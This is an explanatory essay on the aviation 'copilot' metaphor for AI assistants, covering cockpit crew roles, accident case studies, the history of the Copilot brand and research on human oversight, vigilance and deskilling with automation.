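# The Aviation Copilot Metaphor for AI Assistants and Where It Misleads

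## What a copilot is on an airliner

A copilot is the second qualified pilot of an aircraft. Since 2021, when the code-hosting company GitHub previewed a programming assistant called GitHub Copilot, the word has also been a common name for AI assistants that draft text, write code or answer questions for a person who, according to the makers, stays in charge of the work. Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a blog post on the language of AI, traces how the word moved from aircraft to software. Much of what the metaphor suggests about AI assistants depends on facts about cockpits that few passengers know. A copilot does a good share of the flying and is neither a trainee nor the autopilot.

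### Rank, command and task

Merriam-Webster defines *copilot* as "a qualified pilot who assists or relieves the pilot but is not in command" and dates the word to 1927. (Three of the entry's four example sentences in October 2025 were about AI.) The definition is sound, except that "the pilot" implies there is only one. Ask the Pilot's *Pilots and Copilots. Who are These People?* makes the same objection to news reports, explaining that a jetliner has at least two pilots, both fully qualified to operate it, and that the copilot is not an apprentice. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, defines a co-pilot as a licensed pilot serving in any piloting capacity other than pilot in command, excluding anyone aboard only to receive flight instruction. The Brazilian regulator ANAC reproduces this definition in its glossary entry for *co-pilot*.

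Airlines distinguish between a pilot's rank, command of the flight, and the task each pilot has at a given moment, but everyday speech treats them as the same thing.

An airline pilot's rank, or grade of employment, is captain or first officer. "Copilot" is the informal word for a first officer. The captain normally sits on the left and the first officer on the right.

Each flight has one pilot in command, who has final authority over it and responsibility for it. According to *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, the commander of a two-pilot airliner must hold the rank of captain. Neither rank nor seat is enough to identify the commander, because a flight may have two captains aboard and a training captain may command from either seat. If the commander collapses, the first officer takes command.

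At every moment of a flight, one pilot has the task of flying and the other has the task of monitoring. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the pilot flying as the one controlling the aircraft's path at any given time. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. The commander decides before each leg who will fly, and SKYbrary describes sharing the flying as the norm. The magazine Twin and Turbine (2017) reports that most two-pilot crews trade duties on each leg, with the captain typically flying the first.

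So a captain with full authority over a flight may spend it reading checklists and working the radio while the first officer flies. The FAA used to call the person in that role the "pilot not flying", but dropped the term in its *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2003), reasoning that it makes better sense to describe pilots by what they are doing. The pilot in that role also cross-checks the pilot flying, which SKYbrary counts among the most important reasons for having two pilots.

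### A landing with the first officer flying

On July 22, 2013, Southwest Airlines flight 345, a Boeing 737 from Nashville, approached LaGuardia Airport in New York. The first officer was the pilot flying, and the captain, who was in command, was the pilot monitoring. The landing went wrong, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in unusual detail in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

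The first officer began by briefing the approach, which means telling the captain how he intended to fly it. The captain suggested setting the flaps, the wing panels that let an aircraft fly slowly, to 40 degrees for landing, and the first officer agreed. During the descent, the autopilot followed the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that mark the correct line to the runway, and automatic throttles set the engine power.

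From here on the monitoring pilot speaks often. The FAA's 2003 circular, since replaced, gives a sample script for one type of approach. At 1,000 feet above the airfield, the monitoring pilot calls "1,000 ft" and checks that the approach is stable: right track, right speed, flaps and wheels set for landing. The call "minimums" marks the lowest height to which the crew may descend without seeing the runway. If the monitoring pilot then calls "runway in sight", the pilot flying, who may be the first officer or the captain, answers "landing". If the runway is not in sight or a safe landing is not possible, the pilot flying answers "go-around", which means giving up this approach, climbing away and trying again.

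On flight 345, the captain noticed late that the flaps were at 30 degrees. She said "oh we're forty" and moved them to 40 as the aircraft descended through about 500 feet. Southwest's rules required an immediate go-around if the flaps were not in their final position by 1,000 feet, but neither pilot called for one. The captain made the 500-foot call, and between 385 and 361 feet the first officer disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand, correcting for a crosswind.

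Between 200 and 100 feet the aircraft was above the glideslope, the beam that marks the correct angle of descent. The airline's manual specified what the monitoring pilot should say in this case: "glideslope", then a description such as "one dot high", where a dot is a mark on the instrument's scale. The captain, who was monitoring, instead said "get down" three times. At 27 feet, about three seconds before touchdown, she said "I got it" and the first officer replied "okay you got it". The captain was now flying and the first officer was monitoring. The nose wheel struck the runway first and its leg collapsed. Eight of the 149 people aboard had minor injuries.

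Southwest's manual allowed a captain to take control for safety reasons, and the NTSB did not dispute the captain's right to do so. The board objected that she took control at 27 feet to rescue a landing she should have abandoned much earlier by calling a go-around, and it named that attempt as the probable cause of the accident. The takeover also left nobody effectively checking for three seconds, because the captain stopped monitoring in order to fly and the first officer had no time to start. He scanned the altimeter and the airspeed, but he told investigators that the runway was "rushing" up and "there was no time to say anything".

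Her reluctance to go around was common. The NTSB cites audit data from 2011 in which crews continued 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, against their companies' procedures. A captain can also err by not taking control. In a separate incident, the NTSB faulted a captain who called for a go-around and saw the first officer delay setting the thrust for it, but did not take over.

Under the FAA's 2017 guidance, pilots exchanging roles should assign and accept control aloud and briefly describe what the aircraft is doing. The guidance also gives a rule of thumb for takeovers: if the pilot flying has not responded to two successive challenges and safety is at stake, the monitoring pilot says "I have control, going around" and does so. The rule applies regardless of rank, so a first officer who is monitoring may take control from a captain, who remains in command.

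Most handovers are routine. After a first officer's landing, the captain commonly takes the controls on the runway, and the FAA's 2003 list of standard procedures includes an item for this. One reason, which SKYbrary mentions in passing, is that on some aircraft only the left seat has the tiller used to steer on the ground. On the Air Canada Express flight that landed at LaGuardia on March 22, 2026, the first officer handed over about two seconds after touchdown, according to the timings in Michigan Public's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles during the LaGuardia plane crash* (2026). Seconds later the aircraft hit a fire truck that the tower had cleared to cross the runway, and both pilots died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) records the handover without connecting it to the collision. A pilot's rank determines who may command at a particular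 airline, but it indicates little about who has flown more. The Air Canada Express captain had 3,560 flight hours, according to the NTSB report, while the first officer of Southwest 345 had 5,200, including 4,000 as pilot in command.

The captain can also be the one flying, which is closer to what most people picture. Lewis (2026), in *NTSB says United jet was too slow and too low in Newark landing accident*, reports that the captain was flying when a United Airlines Boeing 767 came in to land at Newark in May 2026. The first officer recalled telling the captain "you are still slow and a little low". He told investigators that he did not realize how low they were in time to call for a go-around, according to Marcelo (2026), in *Copilot of United jet that struck a light pole realized flight was low*. The jet clipped a light pole and landed safely. This first officer and the one who flew the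 Southwest approach were both doing a copilot's job.

### The autopilot is not a crew member

An autopilot is equipment that holds or follows a flight path set by the crew. The word is easily confused with "copilot", but an autopilot never fills either of the two working roles. Under FAA guidance, the pilot flying is "always engaged in flying the aircraft", even when the autopilot has control, and must hand over to the other pilot before doing anything that would distract from flying. On Southwest 345, the first officer was the pilot flying even while the autopilot steered, which it did until roughly the last 400 feet.

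The same flight shows how a copilot's job differs from an autopilot's. The autopilot was following the radio beam while the flaps were at the wrong setting. It was the captain's job to notice that the flaps were at 30 degrees instead of the agreed 40, and the pilots' job to decide whether to continue the approach. A copilot can object to a plan, refuse to go along with it and, as a last resort, take control of the aircraft, whereas an autopilot keeps to its path until a pilot changes the path or the autopilot disconnects. Even experts sometimes refer to automation as if it were a person. The FAA describes the display of active automatic modes as depicting "who is doing what", with the quotation marks in the original.

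Two pilots become a crew partly through training in crew resource management, which teaches them to share information, divide work and challenge each other's errors. The FAA uses the term more broadly, to mean the effective use of everything available to the crew, including people, hardware and information, to achieve a safe and efficient flight.

### How the metaphor works

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. Here the target is a person working with an AI assistant, and the source is an airline cockpit. A mapping pairs the parts of one with the parts of the other: the AI assistant with the copilot, the user with the pilot in command, and the task with the flight. An entailment is something a listener infers about the target because it is true of the source. For example, anyone who knows that the pilot in command outranks the copilot will infer that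 a user may overrule an AI copilot.

People who hear an AI assistant called a copilot do not assume that everything true of a copilot is true of the software. No one expects it to need rest breaks or pass a medical examination. But no rule determines which inferences to keep and which to drop, so the metaphor can leave a user with a false belief about the assistant even if nobody has said anything false about it.

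Two parts of this mapping are awkward. First, the aircraft has no obvious counterpart. Authorities license the people in a cockpit and certify the equipment under separate rules, but the metaphor makes an AI assistant a crew member even though it is also the machine. Second, "pilot" can mean the person who commands or the person who flies. The metaphor still fits a user who hands a task to an AI assistant and reviews the result, because on Southwest 345 the copilot did most of the work and the commander checked it. People who take "pilot" to mean the person who flies will be too quick to reject the metaphor when the software does most of the work.

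*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2024) plainly uses "pilot" to mean the one who commands when it says that "the co-pilot is not the pilot". It takes the metaphor to imply a partner that works under human direction, converses fluently, has some agency in pursuing shared goals, combines broad scope with particular skills, and can serve as a backup that monitors and takes over tasks when needed. The metaphor also has implications about everything that surrounds a copilot, which are easier to overlook because they can be taken for granted on an airliner. Four of these matter most for AI assistants. All four held on Southwest 345, so they do not guarantee a good landing, but without them the NTSB could hardly have stated who should have said what, and at what height.

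1. **Someone is in command.** One identified person has final authority over the flight and answers for it, whoever is flying.
2. **That person is qualified.** The commander has the licence and the training for this type of aircraft.
3. **The equipment is certified.** An aviation authority has approved the design of the aircraft, autopilot included, after its maker showed that it meets safety rules.
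4. **The two work as a trained crew.** Both pilots have practised the same callouts, cross-checks and handovers, so that two people who have never met can fly together.

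## How copilot became a name for AI assistants

### Electronic crew members

Military engineers were trying to build a machine that could do some of a second pilot's work decades before anyone sold office software called Copilot. From 1986 to 1992, the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme called the Pilot's Associate. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) describes a system that would analyse the aircraft and its surroundings and give the pilot real-time recommendations on the mission and tactics. The programme's stated aim was to assist aircraft commanders in all cockpit decision-making, according to Good Science Project's history of three DARPA projects, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

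The Pilot's Associate was part of Strategic Computing, DARPA's large computing effort of the 1980s, and was meant to do more than help pilots. *The Pilot's Associate* (Rouse and Hummel, 1987) lists among the project's objectives a realistic setting for testing Strategic Computing's work on speech processing, knowledge-based systems and parallel computing.

By 1988, engineers had more modest results to show. Payne (1988) describes the project's first demonstration, which produced prototypes of four expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. One assessed the situation, one planned the mission and one coordinated the others. The fourth, which got most of the attention, used their output to manage the information in the cockpit. The team ran the prototypes on a specialized computer and in a flight simulator. This was only two years into a six-year programme, so it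 doesn't show what the whole programme achieved. But in 2009, 17 years after the programme ended, *A UAV Pilot's Associate* was still arguing for the technology's relevance, this time to people who fly uncrewed aircraft from thousands of miles away. This suggests that the technology had not become standard equipment.

The Associate advised the pilot. It did some of the monitoring pilot's job and none of the flying, yet researchers in the field already spoke of a crew. In September 1990 the German, British and US air forces held their second joint workshop on the subject in Ingolstadt, and Wright Laboratory published the proceedings in 1992 as *The Human-Electronic Crew: Is the Team Maturing?* The image had also reached designers of ordinary computers, since the computer scientist Mark Weiser was objecting to it by 1992.

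DARPA later took on the second pilot's job with ALIAS, a system that could work the controls. In a 2016 demonstration, a robot with a claw moved the throttle of a Cessna Caravan from the right-hand seat. For the Black Hawk helicopter, Sikorsky's engineers instead began connecting the system directly to the aircraft. Drozeski explained in a text from DARPA (2018) that the aim was to integrate ALIAS with all the switches, circuit breakers and instruments, so that it would give a crew member something "really like a co-pilot". This use of the word is stricter than that of most software companies because it requires the machine to be able to fly the aircraft.

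### GitHub's pair programmer

The software brand does not seem to come from any of this. Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, told its story in a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*. In June 2020 GitHub had early access to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. Staff watched on a video call as their colleague Oege de Moor tested whether it could write code, and found that it could, with flaws. By August a version tuned for programming solved 92% of the coding exercises that GitHub's engineers had collected, and about 52% of a harder set, in which it had to write the body of a function taken from an open-source project.

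The same month, de Moor and others circulated an internal paper about an automated programmer. In the talk *The AI Evolution*, Rodriguez (2023), GitHub's vice-president of product, credited this paper with starting the project. He gave its title as "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?", but the slide behind him had "AI pair Programmer". It is unclear which version GitHub's staff read in 2020. The extra word matters because a pair programmer cannot work alone.

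GitHub first tried the software in pull requests, the stage at which programmers submit changes for colleagues to review. This is about the closest programming comes to a cockpit cross-check, and Rodriguez recalled that the product "was not good in there". Code completion worked much better. A developer typed some code, or a comment in plain English describing what the next code should do, and a possible continuation appeared in the editor as "ghost text". The developer could accept it with the Tab key or ignore it and keep typing. Speed was essential because a suggestion that took seconds to arrive would interrupt the developer's work. Rodriguez said the original model often responded in under a tenth of a second.

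When GitHub launched the technical preview of Copilot in June 2021, the product only suggested code, offering "whole lines or entire functions". Dohmke described the original as "only auto completion" and compared it to a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Unlike a copilot in a cockpit, the software did not watch the developer's work for mistakes, object to a bad plan or take over. The developer decided what to build, judged every suggestion and was responsible for the result. In cockpit terms, the developer was in command, flying and monitoring all at once.

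The headline of the launch announcement used a second metaphor, "your AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two people share one screen. One types while the other reviews each line and thinks ahead, and they often swap roles. These roles match those of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring well, but pair programming has no commander. The name "copilot" suggests that the developer outranks the software, whereas a pair programmer would be an equal. Making Science Public notes that a GitHub page also carried the title "Command your craft", which again gives the developer the senior role.

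Neither the copilot nor the pair programming metaphor fitted the preview of GitHub Copilot well, and pair programming arguably fitted it worse. The second programmer in a pair is there to check what the first one types, whereas a person using GitHub Copilot had to check what the software typed.

Dohmke called the name "a stroke of genius" and credited it to a developer called Alex. He said Alex's boss was a hobby pilot, so the name would appeal to him. The boss was Nat Friedman, who ran GitHub at the time. Dohmke was recalling this about three years later and was partly guessing at what Alex had in mind. If he was right, the name was first chosen to appeal to one man who knew well what a copilot does. Dohmke's story doesn't mention the Pilot's Associate or how a person and a program should divide authority.

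### From assistant to companion

In his 2023 talk, Rodriguez said GitHub Copilot had more than a million developers as users and brought in over $100 million a year. This success gave Microsoft, which had bought GitHub in 2018, an obvious reason to reuse the name, and in 2023 it did so on a large scale. Making Science Public lists Microsoft 365 Copilot for office work, Windows Copilot, and the chatbot Bing Chat, which became Copilot. Microsoft said it renamed Bing Chat to bring over "the same familiarity" the brand had gained elsewhere. The technology site Ars Technica counted roughly a dozen products with the name.

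Microsoft, which had called its software an assistant, also began calling Copilot a companion. Unlike "assistant," the word "companion" doesn't imply a task or a person whose task it is. People don't ask whether a companion is qualified, which of the two is in command, or what callouts they should make at 1,000 feet. When "copilot" means a companion, it loses almost all the meaning specific to an airliner.

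The companion idea peaked in October 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, who led Microsoft's consumer AI, announced 12 new features. Suleyman (2025) wrote that they would make Copilot "more personal". VentureBeat's *Microsoft Copilot gets 12 big updates for fall* quotes him calling Copilot a promise that AI can be "helpful, supportive, and deeply personal". One feature let up to 32 people share a session, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft unveils major Copilot update focused on personal and human-centred AI*. The voice mode also gained an animated character called Mico.

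Some of these features lasted less than a year. On August 13, 2026, Microsoft began merging its consumer and business apps, and Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*, reported that the company would remove Mico, group chats and podcasts. Microsoft also dropped the consumer version of Deep Research, which wrote detailed reports. The merged app is called just "Copilot" (Windows Central, *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout*), but it still separates home from work, and Microsoft states on its support page that data does not flow between personal and work accounts.

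Microsoft had sold Windows computers suited to running AI as "Copilot+ PCs", but Endicott (2026) reported in September 2026, in *Microsoft’s big week*, that the company had quietly retired that label too. The label had always fit the metaphor poorly, because a laptop on which a person and an AI assistant work together is more like the aircraft than the copilot.

### Copilot, Cowork and Autopilot

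In the same week, Microsoft relaunched Copilot as a product for getting work done with much less of the user's attention. The new app has a Home section, which combines a chatbot with Cowork, and a Code section, where users build small programs by describing them. Cowork is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human input between steps. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* describes the latest version of Microsoft 365 Copilot as "moving beyond assistance", which fits poorly with a name for someone who assists.

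*A new OS for work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the third section, Autopilot, was previously called Scout, and that the user gives it a name, a role and a goal. It runs on Microsoft's computers with its own identity and memory, and keeps working when the user is away. *Copilot Autopilot is coming* (Quickenden, 2026), a blog post by a technology writer, describes a progression in which a user asks Chat a question, delegates a piece of work to Cowork, and gives Autopilot an ongoing responsibility that may last for weeks. At Ignite, Microsoft's November conference, the company showed an Autopilot called Sebastian that had drafted 40 replies to messages, ordered them by priority and queued them for a person to edit.

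In a cockpit, a copilot exercises judgement and an autopilot does not, but Microsoft's Autopilot has far more discretion than the Copilot of 2021. It watches for new messages, tracks what its user has promised to do and picks out the decisions that need a person. Microsoft is presumably using the everyday sense of "on autopilot", meaning that something carries on without anyone attending to it. Two years before Microsoft made the word a product name, "When copilot becomes autopilot", a 2024 preprint by Advait Sarkar cited by Making Science Public, used it to criticize a drift towards leaving control to AI systems.

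On November 17, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced that Home was generally available, that Code would follow within weeks, and that Autopilot was beginning to reach customers in Microsoft's early-access programme. Cowork is therefore a better guide than Autopilot to what an ordinary business customer can do with Copilot at the end of 2026. With Cowork, Spataro invites customers to "hand off a whole workflow".

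The 2021 version of GitHub Copilot stopped after each suggestion and waited for a keystroke, whereas newer Copilot software can keep working through a task. It does this with a harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. In October, Microsoft (2026) renamed the "GitHub Copilot harness" the "Microsoft Copilot harness". In the company's own tests, when a tool failed, agents using this harness kept trying to solve the problem in 84% to 91% of cases, compared with fewer than 7% with the standard harness.

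### Nerlich's charge of strategic ambiguity

Brigitte Nerlich, the linguist who writes Making Science Public, argued in July 2026 that "copilot" is useful because it has two meanings. Her argument builds on work by LaCroix and colleagues about AI terms such as "hallucination" and "alignment", which have a narrow technical definition and a much broader everyday sense. A company can be held to the narrow definition while it profits from the broad one. For "copilot", Nerlich takes the narrow meaning to be something that assists but does not command, and the broad one to be a companion or partner. She claims that the ambiguity is "monetised in two directions at once", because companies sell capability and autonomy to investors, which justify the price, and subordination and safety to users and regulators, since a human remains in control.

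She adds that the prefix "co-" implies togetherness, which is harder to criticize than the servitude implied by "assistant" or the independence implied by "agent."

Microsoft has said both kinds of thing. On the day of the 2025 release, Suleyman told the public that technology should work "in service of people, not the other way around". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Update as Nadella Highlights ‘AI Platform Shift’* reports that the release coincided with chief executive Satya Nadella's annual letter to shareholders, which focused on the AI platform shift. This fits the pattern Nerlich describes, but it is weak evidence for her explanation, because chief executives write to shareholders about strategy and product chiefs talk to customers about service in other industries too. Nerlich's post quotes no statement to an investor or a regulator in which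 the word "copilot" serves the purpose she attributes to it.

The 2026 material is harder to reconcile with her account, in which a vague word keeps autonomy and control apart, because Microsoft now promises both to the same customers. *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) tells business customers that the agent works around the clock, "pulling you in only for the decisions that need you", and further down the page promises "Full visibility. Full control." Jacob Andreou, the executive who presented the new Copilot, was blunter. Constantin reports that he said, in consecutive sentences, that autonomy and flexibility are the mark of an amazing long-running agent and that they also make such agents "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

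Nerlich's remark about money has held up better than her remark about audiences. Quickenden points out that Microsoft charges for Autopilot by usage, on top of the $30 Copilot licence. Customers therefore pay more as they hand over more work. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for supervising agents. Microsoft (2026) announced that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, and that this raised the question of who owns each one. The company earns money from both autonomy and control, but it does so through two products with different names and stated purposes, and it does not need the word "copilot" to sell either.

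The name also has an innocent explanation, which is the better one for the early years. "Copilot" is a familiar word for a skilled helper. A developer chose it, apparently to please a boss who flew planes, for a product so limited that it had no autonomy to play down. The product made money, so Microsoft put the name on other products, as companies often do. If Microsoft had planned to exploit the word's ambiguity, it would probably have used the name more consistently, rather than for an autocomplete tool, a chatbot with an animated face and a range of laptops.

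This explains how the ambiguity arose, but the ambiguity can still do harm. Microsoft kept the name as the products changed. A customer who learned in 2021 that Copilot suggests and the person decides was right, but has been given no new word to show that Cowork is a different arrangement. Microsoft could benefit from this without intending it. "Autopilot" is a more candid name, but Microsoft presents the product as "Autopilot in Microsoft Copilot", which keeps the older, more reassuring word as the overall brand.

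How far the reassurance is justified depends more on a setting than on the name. In Microsoft's demonstration, Autopilot fills in an expense claim from receipts in the user's inbox and checks with the user before submitting it, much as a subordinate would. But the customer's administrators can choose to have the agent's actions approved automatically, and the product is still called Copilot if they do.

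## The design argument for treating AI as a copilot

Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, two researchers at Microsoft, make the most careful case for the word "copilot" in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. They posted it as a preprint in November 2023 and published a revised version in 2024. Microsoft sells products under the Copilot name, but the argument does not depend on them, and much of the article consists of warnings.

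Sellen and Horvitz call "co-pilot" a useful metaphor for how AI is "intended to act" in relation to its user. Because their argument is about design, they can admit that a particular AI assistant makes a poor copilot and reply that someone should build a better one. A critic has to show either that designers should aim for a different role or that the lessons of aviation do not carry over to AI assistants.

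### From the word to final control

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Calling an AI system a copilot implies, above all, that it works under human direction, and also that it can back up the pilot.
2. The pilot directs the copilot, and gives it responsibilities and takes them away.
3. The copilot understands enough to do its part, while the pilot has a wider understanding that includes the copilot's contribution.
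4. The person using an AI assistant should therefore make the critical decisions and keep final control and responsibility.
5. Aviation has decades of experience with people who supervise automation, and designers of AI assistants can learn from it.

The copilot in this argument is more obedient than the one on an airliner. Sellen and Horvitz describe it as "subservient to direction from the pilot". A first officer also carries out the captain's decisions, but FAA guidance allows the first officer to take control after two unanswered challenges. If only the pilot can assign tasks, the copilot is no use as a backup when the pilot makes a mistake.

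The claim about understanding is the weakest step. If a captain always knew everything the first officer knew, cross-checks would be pointless. The claim is more plausible if it is about purposes. Someone who asks an AI assistant to summarize a report usually knows who will read the summary and what they need to decide, and the assistant may not. That is a good reason for the person to decide what happens to the summary, but it does not show that the person can tell whether the summary is accurate, especially when the assistant knows more about the subject.

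Sellen and Horvitz defend a clear hierarchy with the human in charge because it makes explicit who is accountable. They do not claim that human control always gives better results, and they cite research in which machines made more accurate predictions and diagnoses than people. Accountability is a more modest reason for human control, but it will last longer because it does not depend on people remaining better than machines at the task. The hierarchy also leaves users answerable for results that their oversight may not improve, and the article cites Elish's work on operators who take the blame for badly designed systems.

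The preprint said that users should control how and when they engage with the work. The published version added that they should also control the degree of oversight, and that they may prefer automation without detailed oversight when the stakes are low and they understand the AI's behaviour well. On this view, a person can have final control of a task while choosing not to monitor it.

### Vigilance

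Sellen and Horvitz take their aviation lessons largely from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. The central irony is that a designer who considers people unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves people with the remaining tasks, which may be the hardest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

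People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge, citing experiments Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

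Bainbridge also saw a problem that would remain even if the operator never lost attention. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the original task, it is unclear why it should be good enough for checking the results.

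Sellen and Horvitz advise designers to keep people involved in the work and to be cautious about how much a system does before a person has to step in. They also suggest considering when the AI should monitor the person instead, as a spelling checker does. That would bring an AI assistant much closer to the role of pilot monitoring. Most AI copilots do the reverse, producing something for the user to check.

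The half-hour limit applies better to some AI products than to others. Someone supervising an AI agent all afternoon is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator. Someone reading a paragraph they have just asked for can take their time and doesn't have to keep watch. In both cases, the person may have to check a machine that is better at the task than they are.

### Takeover, and what happened on Flight 006

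A person who has not been controlling a process has no detailed picture of its current state. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system gets no such preparation, at a time when something has probably gone wrong.

Sellen and Horvitz illustrate this with China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on February 19, 1985, with 274 people aboard. They write that reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure contributed to the pilot's disorientation and to a 30,000-foot plunge. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) supports this but gives a more complicated account.

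The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when its No. 4 engine, the outer one on the right, failed to speed up with the other three. About a minute and a half later it stopped producing power. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not. It turned the control wheel to the left instead, first by about 7 degrees, then by 20, and finally by 22.9 degrees, which was as far as it could go.

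From then on the aircraft rolled slowly to the right. The captain was watching the airspeed, which was falling, and did not notice the roll on the instrument next to it. He disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster and regain speed. By then the right wing was down about 64 degrees. Over the next 33 seconds the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet and rolled almost all the way round. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after coming out of the clouds and seeing the horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and parts of the tail had torn off.

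Bainbridge had described this kind of failure two years earlier. An automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can, and Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should "fail obviously". The NTSB likewise found that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have felt the wheel turning further and further to the left as he corrected.

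The board named the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The procedure in his training manual was to apply rudder and then disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure. He was paying close attention, but to the wrong instrument. Although it was after two in the morning in Taipei and the crew had been flying for almost ten hours, the board decided that the evidence did not show that boredom or fatigue had impaired him.

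The aircraft also had a copilot, the first officer, who told the captain that the airspeed was dropping, called a relief engineer forward to help, and warned that the aircraft was banking right. The NTSB found that he performed these copilot's duties in good time, but they were not enough to prevent the upset. He recalled seeing only a slight bank when he looked up from his radio call. The captain was already disconnecting the autopilot, and soon the first officer was disoriented too. The captain had asked him only to handle the radio, although he was qualified to fly the aircraft while the captain dealt with the engine.

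Sellen and Horvitz recommend that AI systems give better feedback and alerts, and help users understand what the system is doing and when to step in. Bainbridge's advice depended on the time available and the cost of stopping. If stopping is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down. If the process has to continue, as it does for an aircraft in flight, operators must practise their responses until they become automatic, or the machine must respond by itself.

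Most AI assistants can be stopped without harm. Unlike a pilot in flight, a user with a half-finished draft can take an hour to work out what is wrong with it. Taking over is harder when an AI agent has already sent messages or changed files, because stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. Even then, the main difficulty will usually be lost context rather than lack of time. A person who returns to a task after an agent has worked on it for a day needs something like the plant operator's half-hour to catch up.

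### Loss of skill

Skills fade when people do not use them. Bainbridge explained that an experienced operator can adjust a process smoothly, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After long enough spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Knowledge also fades without use, and people build it by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.

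Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a period in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. The most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Sellen and Horvitz point to simulator sessions in which instructors introduce faults for pilots to diagnose. They suggest designing AI systems as coaches, so that users learn skills they keep when the system is switched off. In 2024 they wrote that researchers understood very little about how handing work to AI would affect people's skills.

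Some evidence now comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor moves the camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist. The study compared procedures performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

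The study was not randomized, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier doctors may find fewer growths (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

A Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too.)

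| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their rate after it was gone looks higher than before, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure. For the experienced doctors, the results were compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp after AI to 12% higher odds. That range allows for a small loss of skill, but it doesn't include the Polish study's estimate of 31% lower odds.

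Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but fallen into the habit of waiting for the software to point things out. That habit would still matter to anyone who uses AI on some days and works without it on others. But the trials used different measures, and some of the less experienced Norwegians did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Software that draws boxes on a video is also more like a cockpit alert than a copilot.

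### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates, or to miss what it fails to report. Bainbridge came close to this idea, without using the term, in observing that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

The report on Flight 006 describes two earlier accidents that show the bias more clearly than Flight 006 does. In 1982 at Boston and in 1984 at New York, the crews of two DC-10s let automatic throttles control their speed on approach. The throttles kept both aircraft well above the speeds the pilots had entered. According to the NTSB, both crews left the system on, and both aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The pilots had chosen the correct speeds themselves, so they knew enough to see that something was wrong.

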